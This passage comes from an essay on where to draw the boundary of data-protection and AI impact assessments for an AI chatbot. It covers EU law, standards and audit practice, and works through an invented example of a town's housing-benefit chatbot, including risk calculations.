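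Weak bargaining power is only part of the explanation for these numbers. Amnesty International was refused access when it tried to audit the Indian state of Telangana's own system for matching people's records. A national government in Latin America has a model that scores 3.9 million children for welfare risks. Eticas, the organisation behind the paper, finished an audit of that model in 2020, but nobody has published the report. In both cases somebody knew or could have found out how the system worked, but the public did not know.

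Others sometimes had the power to insist on access. In Buenos Aires, two civil-society groups went to court over a facial-recognition system meant for finding fugitives. Court-appointed experts found that it had run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list. Galdon Clavell and Magaard think that development banks and charitable funders could achieve more by paying for AI projects only if an independent auditor examines them. Eticas carries out such audits and would benefit, but the proposal makes sense because a funder can insist on access before spending the money, when the supplier still has something to lose by refusing.

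### An excuse or a finding

The town could keep its assessment narrow, arguing that nobody can assess what they cannot see. Cobbe and colleagues give this view some support. They write that the accountability horizon makes effective risk management "difficult if not impossible", and they doubt that risk management is a suitable way to govern such systems. They also warn that a law that demands the impossible may lead organisations to pretend to comply. For example, a benefits office that had to vouch for its model's training data would probably copy a paragraph from the supplier's website.

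However, Cobbe and colleagues want accountability to follow each organisation's actual role, and they do not conclude that deployers may ignore the parts they cannot see. A company would not have to answer for an outcome that its supporting service does not meaningfully affect, and nobody would have to answer for the whole chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. This seems fair to the town, which should not have to answer for a fault deep inside the supplier's systems.

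Knowledge is an awkward basis for responsibility, though, because an organisation could reduce its share by not asking. The town would bear less responsibility if it never questioned the filter company than if it asked and got an alarming reply. The last criterion, what a party could have prevented, partly corrects this, since a town that could easily have asked could also have acted on the answer. But a later reader of the assessment can apply this criterion only if the town recorded whether it asked.

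I therefore think the limited view excuses not knowing something, but not leaving it out of the assessment. An assessment that stops at the town's own web page looks the same whether the town did not ask, asked and got no answer, or learned that the supplier does not know either, though these are quite different situations. The earlier argument for recording parts that nobody can inspect, made about Apple and Google's framework, applies equally to companies the town has never heard of. The town cannot name those companies, but it can record that its model supplier would not provide a list of sub-processors.

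The main objection to recording gaps is that the list could become so long that nobody would read it. Widder and Nafus saw how easily such documents turn into paperwork for contractors. The town can keep the list short by applying the same cut-off rule that left out the phone's chip and including only gaps that could change what the town does. If the filter company will not say whether its staff read messages, the town should record that, because it could warn tenants not to mention their health or choose another filter.

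A recorded gap can also help other organisations. If twenty towns had each recorded that the same filter company had not answered this question, they could jointly demand an answer before renewing their contracts.

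## What laws, standards and audit practice place inside the boundary

EU data-protection law already requires the town to know certain things about its suppliers, so the town cannot draw its assessment boundary entirely as it likes. The EU's AI Act may require it to know more from December 2027. Standards and audit reports are voluntary unless a contract requires them, but much of what suppliers send the town will follow their rules, including those on what to leave out.

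### Every processor by name

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities. In July 2024 the Danish authority asked it how far down a chain of processors a controller has to look. The EDPB's *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024) gives different answers for different kinds of information:

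| Information | What the controller has to do |
|---|---|
| Name, address, contact person and task of every processor and sub-processor | Have it readily available at all times, however low the risk |
| Whether each of them offers sufficient safeguards | Check in every case, and more thoroughly when the risk is high |
| Contracts between processors and their sub-processors | Ask for copies when there is a reason, such as a breach, and check samples |

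The reasons for the first row are practical. If a tenant asks who received her data, she is in principle entitled to names, not just categories such as "IT service providers". The town also can't react quickly to a breach at a company it has never heard of. The processor should supply the list without being asked and keep it up to date.

For the second row, the town may rely on what its processor tells it, provided the information demonstrates compliance. If the answers look incomplete or raise questions, the town has to ask again or check for itself. It can use questionnaires, certificates, outside audit reports or its own inspections. The EDPB adds that contract clauses alone cannot show that the promised safeguards are in place.

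This makes a supplier's refusal to name its sub-processors more serious than an ordinary gap in the assessment. A processor needs the controller's written authorisation before it brings in a sub-processor, so the town should be able to find out about every company in a lawful chain. If the model supplier refuses to list its sub-processors, and the town records the refusal but launches the chatbot anyway, it has more or less documented its own breach of the law.

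The opinion is also relevant to the court order that suspended OpenAI's 30-day deletion period. Contracts often let a processor depart from the customer's instructions when a law or a binding government order requires it. The EDPB says the parties should consider, before signing, whether a non-EU country's law could prevent compliance with the GDPR. On this reading, the town should have asked what a US court could do to the tenant's messages.

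However, the opinion covers only companies that process personal data on the controller's behalf. LiteLLM's developers wrote a program that runs on the town's own server and do not normally receive the town's data. Mixpanel analysed visits to OpenAI's website for OpenAI's own purposes. A complete list of the town's processors would probably have included neither, although attackers used both to get at information about customers or their keys. The Robert Koch-Institut's list would have omitted Apple and Google for a similar reason.

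### How the supplier trained the model

EDPB Opinion 28/2024 (EDPB, 2024) extends the deployer's questions to the time before it chose the model. It considers a case in which a developer unlawfully trains a model on personal data, some of those data remain in the model, and a different organisation deploys it.

The national authorities should look at whether the second organisation made an "appropriate assessment" of the model's origins. The assessment should consider the source of the training data, for instance whether they came from a data breach, and whether an authority or court has found that the developer broke the law. How thorough it must be depends partly on the risks to the people whose data went into the training. In the town's case, most of these people are not its tenants. They might be people in another country who once wrote about their health in an online forum.

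The opinion concerns whether the town's own use of the model is lawful, which the training may affect. It does not make the town responsible for the training itself, so it does not conflict with the *Fashion ID* judgment, in which the shop was not responsible for operations it had no part in determining. The town also has a practical reason to find out whether the training was lawful, because an authority can order a developer to erase unlawfully used data or, in some cases, the whole model. The chatbot would then stop working unless the town replaced the model at short notice.

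Model developers disclose little about their training data, so the town cannot trace where the data came from. It can easily search for published decisions against the developer. That search seems close to the minimum, because the EDPB stresses findings that a deployer "could not ignore".

The town should not rely on the developer's word alone. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must sign a declaration of conformity that includes a statement that the system complies with data-protection law. The EDPB says that authorities may take this declaration into account but need not treat it as conclusive.

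### A field for what the assessor left out

The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026), adopted as a draft in March 2026, has a scope field in which the controller enters what it considered, what it left out and why. If the Robert Koch-Institut had filled in such a field in 2020, it would at least have had to explain in one place, where its critics could find it, why it left out the data on the phone.

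The form is not compulsory, and organisations can use another format if it contains everything Article 35 requires (Hayes Solicitors, *EDPB Publish Template DPIA*). But it is likely to become influential, because the EDPB (2026) announced that after the consultation, which ended on 9 June 2026, all the national authorities would either adopt the final version or make their own forms compatible with it.

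The instructions for filling it in, the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026), come close to what the FIfF analysts had asked for. The controller should describe the full chain of controller, processors and sub-processors, follow the data from collection to deletion, and then list the assets the processing depends on. The examples include "APIs and models", data centres, contracts, and people such as support staff and decision-makers, so both the model API and the caseworker belong on the town's list.

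Under the explainer's cut-off rule, an asset belongs on the list if its compromise would plausibly affect people's rights in a non-trivial way. "Very small, generic, or easily substitutable elements" usually do not need their own entry.

The first half of this rule is sound and resembles the harm rule. The second half could mislead a hurried assessor. The town could replace the LiteLLM gateway within days, which makes it easily substitutable, but the gateway holds the keys to every model supplier. How quickly the town can replace a part affects how long an outage lasts, but not how much an attacker can steal from that part. The explainer partly addresses this by listing assets that control access to data among those to include.

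Two other instructions in the explainer would have improved the Corona-Warn-App's assessment. The controller has to list the risks that remain when everything works as designed, separately from those caused by faults and attacks. The first group includes a warning triggered through a wall by a neighbour's phone, and a caseworker reading about an illness unrelated to the tenant's claim. The explainer also notes that a very severe risk may be unacceptable however unlikely it is. The Corona-Warn-App team multiplied damage by likelihood, which can give a severe but unlikely risk a low score.

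The controller must also state whether each safeguard is planned, partly in place or fully in place, and needs evidence that a safeguard works before listing it as fully in place. A promise to delete IP addresses after a "technical second" would have counted only as planned until someone had checked the servers.

The form has tables for controllers and for processors, but none for a company that is neither. Apple and Google could still appear in the list of assets as the makers of software the app needed, though an assessor who starts from the table of processors could easily miss them.

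It also leaves open how much processing one assessment should cover. *Is there a difference in meaning between ‘(a type of) processing’* (2026), a response to the consultation, observes that Article 35 mostly concerns processing operations, whereas the form uses "processing activity" in one place and "the processing" in others. If the unit were a single operation, the town could assess the web page's collection of messages and treat the supplier's model separately. The instruction to describe the full chain suggests that the EDPB intended a wider unit, but the final version should make this explicit.

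### When the AI Act applies to a benefits chatbot

Most of the AI Act's duties concern high-risk systems. One of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III is evaluating, on behalf of a public authority, whether people are eligible for essential public benefits. A chatbot that only explains the general rules probably doesn't do this. If it tells the tenant that she qualifies from a certain date, and the caseworker relies on that, it comes much closer to doing so. The town therefore has to decide what the chatbot is for before it can tell which duties apply.

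These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July 2026 through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The law firm Cooley says the main reason for the delay was that technical standards were not finished, so companies could not tell how to demonstrate compliance.

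Cooley also lists a later date, 2 August 2030, for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. In the Act as adopted in 2024, that date belongs to a rule about systems already in use before the high-risk duties began, so a town that launches a new high-risk chatbot in 2028 should not count on having until 2030 to comply.

Some duties apply whether or not a system is classed as high-risk. Since 2 August 2026, a new chatbot has had to make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI.

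### Does "AI system" mean the app again?

The Act regulates "AI systems", a wider term than "app", so it does not repeat the Robert Koch-Institut's mistake. Under the Act, a model becomes part of an AI system only when somebody adds other components, such as a user interface. The town's AI system would therefore include the web page, the retrieval index, the filter and the model behind the API, whoever runs them.

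Article 9 nevertheless treats this system much like a manufacturer's product. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. Throughout the system's life, the provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. If the town commissions the chatbot and offers it under its own name, it may be both provider and deployer.

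But Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or development, or by supplying adequate technical information. This is a version of the control rule. An overworked caseworker who copies every date without checking puts the tenant at risk, and there may be no change to the software that would prevent this. The provider can warn against it in the instructions, but beyond that the risk is largely outside its assessment.

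Article 27 requires public bodies that use most kinds of high-risk system listed in Annex III to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use the system. They have to describe the process in which they will use it, who it may affect and how it could harm them. They must also explain how people will oversee the system and what happens if something goes wrong, including how to complain. This assessment would cover the caseworker, the tenant's lost rent and her chance to appeal, so in this respect the Act avoids the focus on the app.

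The deployer can base its assessment on the information that the provider has to supply about the technology, and in similar cases it can rely on earlier assessments, including the provider's. What a supplier does with the messages afterwards remains mostly a matter for data-protection law, which the Act leaves in force. The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 lets the deployer refer to or copy sections of its data-protection assessment instead of writing them again. It also requires the AI Office, the EU body that oversees parts of the Act, to produce a questionnaire for deployers.

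So the Act draws the provider's boundary around the product and the deployer's around its use. This division is reasonable if the town compares the two assessments. A wrong starting date might appear as a small error rate in the provider's assessment and as a serious loss in the town's, and only someone who reads both would see that the small rate is unacceptable.

### Who has to hand over information

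Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies it with a model, tool, service or component to make a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act.

This gives the town a legal argument that the Robert Koch-Institut lacked when it dealt with Apple and Google. But the town still has to persuade a much larger company to sign a useful agreement, and a standard contract may describe the "necessary" information only briefly. The article helps the town only when it is the provider. If the town deploys a system that another company provides, the agreement is between that company and its suppliers.

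Free and open-source components are exempt, apart from general-purpose AI models. This is understandable, since a volunteer who publishes a program should not have to negotiate with every town that installs it. But the publisher of a free gateway like LiteLLM would not owe the town such an agreement, so the town would have to get the information by examining the code and its updates, or pay somebody to do so.

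An organisation becomes the new provider of an existing system if it changes the system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. If the town had bought a chatbot for questions about refuse collection and started using it to evaluate claims for housing benefit, the town would become the new provider and the original provider would have to cooperate. Under the European Union's amended text, the original provider would have to give the town adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing.

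That is almost exactly what a deployer needs to know. But the original provider is exempt from the duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A careful company can put such a clause in its standard terms, and many probably will. The town should look for it before buying, because it indicates that the town would have to handle the new use without the provider's help.

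### ISO and NIST guidance

Voluntary standards have the widest wording. ISO/IEC 42005, international guidance published in 2025 on assessing how an AI system affects individuals and society, recommends that an organisation state the scope of its assessment. The organisation should then document the system's intended uses and foreseeable misuse, its data and models, the setting in which people will use it and everyone it may affect. Like the AI Act, the standard is named after the AI system, but an assessor who follows it looks well beyond the software because it also covers the setting and the people affected.

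The standard consists of recommendations, so an organisation cannot be certified against it. A supplier that advertises certification usually means ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation. That certificate shows that the supplier has procedures, including some for its own suppliers. The town would still need to find out what those procedures had revealed about the model it rents.

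NIST, the US standards agency, recommends in its AI Risk Management Framework (2023) that organisations map the risks of all components of an AI system, including third-party software and data. The framework also recommends monitoring ready-made models as part of the system's normal maintenance and planning for the failure of high-risk outside services. NIST's 2024 companion document on generative AI lists twelve main risks, including the integration of components from a value chain.

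"All components" is a good starting point for a list, but assessing every component in full is impossible because a modern AI service can depend on thousands of software packages. NIST leaves the organisation to set its own priorities. Neither body can oblige a supplier to answer questions, so in practice the town gets what its contract entitles it to. The town can make best use of these documents by writing parts of them into the contract, for example a duty for the supplier to give notice before changing the model.

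### Carve-outs in SOC 2 reports

When the town asks its safety-filter company about security, the company will probably send a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines the company's controls against criteria set by the AICPA, the American accountants' association. The report always covers security, but the company chooses whether it also covers availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A report on security alone may therefore contain nothing about how long the company keeps messages.

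Suppose the filter company rents its servers from a cloud host. The accountant can deal with the host in either of two ways:

- Under the *inclusive method*, the report describes the host's relevant controls and the accountant tests them too. The host has to cooperate and sign a statement of its own.
- Under the *carve-out method*, the report names the host's task and lists the controls that the filter company expects it to have, but the accountant does not test them. She does examine how the filter company keeps an eye on the host.

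Most reports use the carve-out method for large cloud hosts, which would otherwise have to take part in the audits of thousands of customers. The host usually has its own SOC 2 report, and the reader is supposed to read the two reports together.

An invented example shows how a gap can arise between them. The filter company keeps blocked messages in a folder in the host's online storage so that its staff can review them. Its SOC 2 report is clean and lists the protection of stored data as a control it expects from the host. The host's report is also clean, but a list near the end makes customers responsible for deciding who can open their storage. Somebody at the filter company has left the folder open to anyone with the link, which exposes the message in which the tenant wrote that she was in despair about her rent.

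A thorough accountant should catch this, because the filter company is responsible for the setting. But she tests selected controls, and she may not look at this one if the company never listed it. Neither report would then contain a false statement, and the town could file both without noticing the problem.

The town can find such gaps by comparing what the filter company expects from the host with what the host expects from its customers. It should ask about any task that each company leaves to the other. The comparison takes an hour or two but requires both companies' reports. The town should also check the dates, because a SOC 2 report on how controls worked over time covers a past period, which may have ended before the company last changed its service.

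### The FedRAMP scope rule

The US government has a stricter procedure for cloud services that its agencies use. Its FedRAMP programme authorises these services after a security assessment. In 2025 it published a new rule for the scope of these assessments, the Minimum Assessment Scope, which requires providers to include every resource likely to handle government data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability.

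Under the second condition, a component is inside the boundary if it could endanger the data, even if it never receives any. For the town's chatbot, a similar rule would include LiteLLM's gateway and probably the system from which the town fetches updates. It would leave out the office's accounting software, even if that software ran in the same data centre.

The provider must also include how it configures and uses third-party services that meet the test. If such a service has no FedRAMP authorisation of its own, the provider must explain why it uses the service, what could happen to the data and what it does to limit the risk. An authorised service therefore needs little further explanation. In the open-folder example, the setting would be inside the filter company's boundary from the start, because it is part of how the company uses the host.

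The FedRAMP rule is close to the harm rule, but it considers only harm to data. If the chatbot gives the tenant last year's income limit, nobody has stolen, altered or lost any data, and the service could pass. A town that borrowed the rule would have to extend it to cover effects on people.

### What energy accounting can teach about cut-offs

Environmental analysts face the same boundary problem and have written more explicit rules for it. A life-cycle assessment adds up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to waste. Since a product's suppliers have their own suppliers, the analyst has to stop tracing the supply chain somewhere. The international standard ISO 14044 lets her leave out inputs based on their mass, energy or environmental significance, but she has to state the criterion and its effect on the results.

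Under EN 15804, the European standard for building products, an analyst who lacks data may ignore inputs that make up no more than 1% of a process's energy use and mass, provided that everything she ignores in a life-cycle stage totals no more than 5%. The second limit prevents many small omissions from adding up to a large one.

Google showed how much a boundary can change a result for AI. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), its researchers calculated how much electricity the company uses to answer a typical text prompt in its Gemini app:

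| Boundary | Energy for the median prompt |
|---|---|
| Only the AI chips while they are working | 0.10 watt-hours |
| Also the ordinary processors and memory, idle machines kept in reserve, and cooling and other overhead | 0.24 watt-hours |

The wider figure is 2.4 times the narrower one for the same service. Both are correct, but they have different uses. The narrower figure helps an engineer compare two chips, while the wider one is better for estimating how much electricity the service needs, because Google could not run the service reliably without reserve machines. The wider figure still excludes training the model, the internet connection and the user's own device. Google listed these omissions, so readers know what they would need to add.

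The town can copy this practice and state the boundary next to the result. "No serious errors in 300 conversations" is more informative if the town adds that the test included the filter but not the caseworkers.

A sensible cut-off for risk has to depend on the worst thing a part could do, not on its share of the traffic, the budget or the code. The percentage cut-offs work for energy use because it adds up, so a part that uses 1% of the electricity can change the total by only about 1%. A small part can do harm out of proportion to its size. Whoever steals one of the chatbot's access keys may be able to use everything it opens, and one line of code in Google's exposure-notification framework was enough to write contact identifiers to the system log.

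The idea behind the 5% limit does transfer, because small risks add up, as they did for software packages. If an assessor leaves out thirty components that each have an independent 1% chance of failing seriously in a year, the chance that at least one of them will do so is about 26%.

### The cost of looking further

Lawyers and data-protection officers have raised concerns about the growing demands. The law firm HSF Kramer writes in *EDPB Opinion How far down the supply chain do controller duties extend* that the opinion on processors appears to place significant additional burdens on controllers. CEDPO (2026), a confederation of European data-protection officers' associations, welcomed the EDPB's form but warned that some fields could become very burdensome without improving the analysis. It suggested separating core questions for everyone from additional ones for complex or risky processing.

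This objection is serious because an overlong form can make an assessment worse. A benefits office has limited working days to assess its chatbot. If staff spend them copying sub-processors' addresses into a table, they may have none left to test whether the chatbot gets starting dates right. CEDPO also notes that organisations may treat the whole exercise as a formality.

CEDPO's remedy for processors goes a little too far, though. It thinks it may often be enough to record a processor's role, its general tasks and the existence of the contract that the GDPR requires. That is adequate for the company that hosts the town's benefit leaflets, which anyone may read. But the model supplier receives the tenant's account of her illness, and the town can't know what happens to her message just because a contract exists.

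The rules require less work than the objection implies. The town needs a complete list of processors, but it does not have to examine all of them equally closely, and it may group minor assets together. CEDPO also proposes two changes that would save work. The first is a short prompt on AI that refers to existing documents under the AI Act. The second is a list of events that trigger a review, such as a new recipient or a change in the AI features, so that the town would not have to repeat the whole assessment every year.

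### Eighty audits or four

Wide boundaries also lead to duplicated work. If twenty towns use the same four suppliers and each town audits all of them, the suppliers undergo eighty audits that cover largely the same questions. One shared audit per supplier would reduce this to four.

Dutch universities took this approach when they commissioned a joint assessment of Copilot through SURF. The law permits it, since the EDPB lists certificates and audit reports from trustworthy third parties among the sources a controller may use. Suppliers have a reason to agree, because answering one detailed set of questions takes less work than answering twenty superficial ones.

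If all twenty towns share an auditor, they all miss whatever that auditor overlooks, whereas one of twenty separate auditors might have found it. The towns can reduce this risk by changing auditors from time to time and by publishing the audit's scope and method so that outsiders can criticise them. An auditor chosen and paid by the supplier also has less reason to ask awkward questions than one hired by the supplier's customers.

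The towns should define the boundary of the joint audit themselves. If they accept the supplier's standard report, they may pay for a thorough carve-out audit that excludes the company they were most worried about.

### More names and less responsibility?

A third objection is that a wide assessment makes it unclear who has to act. If it names ten companies, each can say the other nine are responsible. The engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed already tended to think that preventing harm was somebody else's job, and a long list of other people might reinforce that view.

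*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a legal study supported by Microsoft, argues that responsibility cannot rest only on the organisation using the AI. That organisation may not learn of a risk because suppliers keep it confidential or do not know of it themselves, or because it arises only when their products are combined. But the organisation would remain primarily responsible, so holding suppliers responsible too would not release the town.

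Data-protection law already treats processors in roughly this way. According to the EDPB, the controller makes the final decision to accept a sub-processor and remains responsible for that decision. The first processor is liable to the controller for failures further down the chain. The town can therefore include the filter company's cloud host in its assessment without handing any of its own duties to the tenant.

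Listing risks without saying who will deal with them can dilute an assessment. The EDPB's form addresses this with an action plan, for which the EDPB asks controllers to name the responsible team and give a timetable. An entry such as "storage settings at the filter company: unclear" is of little use to the tenant unless it also states that the town's IT department will ask for proof by 1 March and will switch off the storage of blocked messages if no proof arrives.

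## Drawing the boundary for an AI service: a worked example

A town has to assess its housing-benefit chatbot before residents can use it. The town and all the figures about it below, including the test results, are invented. The figures show how to do the calculations but are not evidence about real chatbots.

Rehak and Kühne describe an order of work that a small office could follow. The assessor first checks whether the law requires an impact assessment, which it almost certainly does here, because tenants will write to a new kind of service about illness and debt. She states the purpose of the processing and lists everyone with an interest in it. She then breaks the processing into steps, including those that involve no technology, and works out who is legally responsible. Next she identifies risks and safeguards, and she ends with recommendations and any risks that have no safeguard.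 If she started with the risks, she would probably think first of the software she knew best.

### Stating the purpose

The town writes that the chatbot explains the housing-benefit rules to residents and gives caseworkers the information they need to follow up. The town adds that the chatbot does not decide claims, and that nobody may use the conversations to look for fraud or to improve a supplier's products.

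If the town had stated the purpose only as "answers questions about housing benefit", it would have covered nothing beyond the answer on the tenant's screen, and an assessor could have left out the caseworker.

Rehak and Kühne's list of interested parties for the Corona-Warn-App included people who did not want to use the app and employers who might demand it. The town's list therefore includes tenants who would rather phone and the town's own fraud investigators, who would find the transcripts useful.

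### Following one question through eight parts

In her message, the tenant mentions her illness and asks whether she can claim and from when. The assessor follows the message from part to part and records what she knows about each one.

| Part and operator | What it receives | Evidence | Remaining assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page and program: the town | Question and answer | Source code, server logs, captured traffic | The tests covered every page a tenant can open |
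| Retrieval index: the town | Question, as a search query | The leaflets themselves | Staff replace a leaflet when the rules change |
| Safety filter: a specialist company | Question and answer | Contract, test messages | No employee reads blocked messages |
| Model API: the model supplier | Question, leaflet passages, instructions | Contract, published policy, 300 test questions | The supplier deletes messages on time and announces new versions |
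| Cloud host: a hosting company | Transcripts, index, logs | Recent audit report, the town's own settings | The host's controls still work as they did when the auditor tested them |
| Analytics: a web-statistics company | IP address, page titles, times | Captured traffic | The company does not link visits to other data |
| Device: the tenant | Everything she types and reads | Tests on four common phones | Nobody else looks at the phone |
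| Caseworker: the benefits office | Transcript | Exercise with 50 made-up transcripts | Caseworkers check real claims as carefully as made-up ones |

The last column is likely to be the most useful later, because each entry is specific enough that someone could prove it wrong if it were. An entry such as "The supplier is reliable" would be too vague to test.

The captured traffic shows that page titles such as "Rent arrears after illness" reach the analytics company, so the town removes the script from the chatbot's pages and counts visitors from its own server logs. The chatbot gives a wrong date in answer to six of 300 test questions about starting dates. The assessor also puts a wrong date into each of the 50 made-up transcripts, and the caseworkers notice only 35 of these errors.

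### Where the three rules disagree

The purpose, control and harm rules all include the web page and its program, the retrieval index and the caseworker. They give different results for the other five parts and for the fraud investigators, who are not on the list of parts.

| | Purpose rule | Control rule | Harm rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety filter | Arguable | Out, except for the choice of company | In |
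| Model API | In | Out, except for the choice of supplier and what the town sends | In |
| Cloud host | In | Only the town's own settings | In |
| Analytics company | Out | Only the script on the page | In |
| Tenant's phone | In | Out | In, for what the page leaves on it |
| Fraud investigators | Out | In | In |

The purpose rule gives an unclear result for the filter, because the chatbot could explain the rules without one.

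The purpose rule also leaves out the fraud investigators, although they could harm the tenant more than most suppliers. If she mentions that her boyfriend often stays the night, an investigator might ask whether he should count as part of her household. A list of suppliers would not include the investigators, because they work for the town. The town bars them from the transcripts and sets up the database to deny their accounts access.

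The assessor includes the tenant's phone under the harm rule only because a partner who borrows it could read the conversation. To prevent this, the page doesn't save anything on the phone and clears the screen after ten minutes without activity. The assessor leaves out the phone's chip under the same cut-off rule as for the Corona-Warn-App.

### What to examine and what to accept

The town examines what it can change: the page and its program, the leaflets, the messages its server sends to suppliers, and the way caseworkers use the transcripts.

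It accepts the cloud host on the host's evidence. The audit report is recent, and the assessor has checked the town's settings against the tasks the report leaves to customers. She writes down the date on which the audited period ended, so that her successor knows when to ask for a new report. If she audited the host herself, she would spend weeks and probably learn little more.

Two risks at the model supplier remain untreated. Nobody at the town can confirm that the supplier deletes messages after 30 days, and the supplier could change the model between two tests. The town names an employee to follow up each risk.

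The filter company has named its sub-processors but won't say whether its employees read blocked messages. Recording this as untreated too would not be enough, because the town can choose another filter and has to check that a processor offers sufficient safeguards. The town decides not to launch with this company unless it gets an answer.

### How the risks combine

The assessor next uses the figures the operators gave her to work out what the parts mean for the service as a whole.

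| | Available | Keeps the message for | People who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page and program | 99.9% | Not stored | 3 IT staff |
| Safety filter | 99.5% | 0 days | Unknown |
| Model API | 99.5% | 30 days | 40 employees of the supplier |
| Cloud host, with the transcripts | 99.9% | 90 days | 12 caseworkers, the same 3 IT staff and 20 employees of the host |
| Whole service | About 98.8% | 90 days | At least 75 |

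Each column needs a different calculation. The tenant gets an answer only if all four parts are working, so if they fail independently, the assessor multiplies their availabilities:

0.999 × 0.995 × 0.995 × 0.999 ≈ 0.988

The chatbot would be down for about 105 of the 8,760 hours in a year. An assessment of the web page alone would give about 9 hours.

The assumption that the parts fail independently matters less here than one might expect. If no two parts were down at the same time, the total would still be about 105 hours. If the failures overlapped as much as possible, the total would fall to 44 hours, the downtime of the least reliable part.

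A backup helps less if it fails at the same time as the main supplier. Suppose the town signs up a second model supplier that is also available 99.5% of the time. If the two fail independently, both will be down at the same time for about 13 minutes a year. But if both depend on the same network company, and that company is down for 9 hours a year, the town will have no model for at least those 9 hours.

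The program could also skip the filter whenever the filter was down. That would reduce the chatbot's downtime from 105 to about 61 hours, but the chatbot would then answer some tenants whose emergencies the filter would have detected, so the town prefers to show its phone number instead.

The service's overall retention period is the longest of the individual periods, because somebody still has the tenant's message until the last copy is deleted. With periods of 0, 30 and 90 days, the overall period is 90 days. If the model supplier agreed to delete messages immediately, there would be fewer copies, but the overall period would still be 90 days. To shorten it, the town would have to delete its own transcripts sooner.

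Transcripts will also last longer than 90 days if the host makes backups. In their model assessment for the corona app, Bock and colleagues asked the controller to examine whether deletion requests must also apply to backups. If the host keeps each backup for 35 days, a copy made on the transcript's last day will exist until day 125, so the town should tell tenants 125 days. A court order could extend the period further, as happened to OpenAI's customers.

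The assessor counts each person who can read the message once, even if that person belongs to several groups. Adding up the rows would give 78, because the three IT employees appear twice. The true number is at least 75, since the filter company has not given a figure for its own staff.

Errors combine in yet another way, because the caseworker can catch a mistake by the chatbot. Suppose 2,000 conversations a year lead to a claim in which the starting date matters. The chatbot gets 2% of the dates wrong, and caseworkers miss 30% of the wrong ones:

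2,000 × 0.02 × 0.3 = 12 claims a year with a wrong date

This figure is quite uncertain. Six errors in 300 questions are compatible with a true error rate from about 0.7% to 4.3%, which would mean between 4 and 26 wrong claims. The calculation also assumes that caseworkers catch the chatbot's real mistakes as often as they caught the ones the assessor made up. If the chatbot mostly fails in complicated cases, where caseworkers might miss 80% of the errors, the result is 32 wrong claims.

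A single risk score for the whole chatbot would hide these differences. The town might pay for a second model supplier, which would improve availability but would not help the tenant whose starting date is wrong.

### Options for a part that nobody can inspect

The town cannot look inside the model supplier's service or the filter company's. It can respond in several ways, and each moves some of the risk or the work elsewhere.

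A stricter contract is the cheapest option. It could forbid the supplier's employees to read messages and require a month's notice before a new model version. If the supplier broke these terms, the town might get compensation if it noticed the breach, but the tenant would gain little from that. Whoever checks that the supplier complies would therefore have to do much of the work.

The town could also send less data by using a program on its own server to remove names and addresses before a message leaves. If 4,000 of the 10,000 conversations a year contain a name and the program misses 3% of them, 120 conversations will still go out with a name in them. The assessment would also have to cover the removal program. Removing too much could spoil the answer, because the model cannot work out a starting date without knowing when the tenant's income fell.

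Bock and colleagues proposed that a separate operator remove IP addresses from uploads. They added that this operator must have no interest of its own in the data, and that the law should protect it from having to hand the data over. Separating the operators is harder with a chatbot. The town's server already does part of this job, because the model supplier sees the town's IP address instead of the tenant's. A regional IT cooperative could receive the messages first, so that the town would not see the tenant's IP address either.

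But a daily key identifies hardly anyone once the address is removed, while a message that mentions an illness and an employer may identify the tenant on its own. The cooperative would also be one more organisation that could fail or leak data.

A different safeguard from the model assessment suits the transcripts better. Bock and colleagues wanted server access to require two people. If users had no anonymisation service, an outside institution had to help control access, or the processing could not start. The town could let its IT staff open old transcripts only together with the data-protection officer of a neighbouring town. This would protect tenants against a curious administrator, but urgent repairs would take longer.

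Running an open-weight model on the town's own machines removes a supplier. This is fairly easy for the safety filter, because a small model can sort messages into acceptable and unacceptable. The town would have to test the model, update it and take responsibility for any emergency it missed, but the town would know who could read a blocked message.

The drawbacks are greater for the main language model. If the town's own machine were available only 99% of the time, the chatbot's downtime would rise from 105 to about 148 hours a year. The town would know which model was running and how long messages were kept, but not what data the developer had used to train the model. If the town rented the machine, messages would still pass through the host's computers.

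The last option is not to launch. If each of the 10,000 conversations became an eight-minute phone call, staff would need about 1,330 extra hours a year. The office already cannot keep up with calls, so some tenants would probably give up and apply late.

Bock and colleagues specified in advance when the app should be suspended. If phones were passing its data to Apple or Google, the controller had to reassess the risk with the supervisory authority and suspend the processing if the risk was too high, for example because more than 10,000 smartphones were affected. Any national app would exceed that number almost at once. They also considered the risk too high if nobody could rule out that a widely used Android setting forwarded the identifiers to Google, which is very difficult to do with closed software. Still, it is a good idea to set a limit before launch, when nobody has got used to the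 service yet. The town decides to withdraw the chatbot if more than 1% of its answers in a full test contain a serious error.

### Giving the chatbot less to do

The chatbot gave six wrong dates in 300, so it fails that test. But the town can remove the task that causes the harm and keep the rest of the service.

Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, offer a useful way to choose the task. They distinguish the interface boundary, where users interact with a service and it passes work on to other systems, from the accountability boundary, where somebody reviews the result and answers for it. A company can easily hand over the interface to an AI system and still be unable to hand over accountability. What it should keep depends on how hard an output is to verify and whether somebody else can take responsibility for it. If only the core of a task is hard to verify or hand over,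 they expect the company to keep that core and let outside services do the rest.

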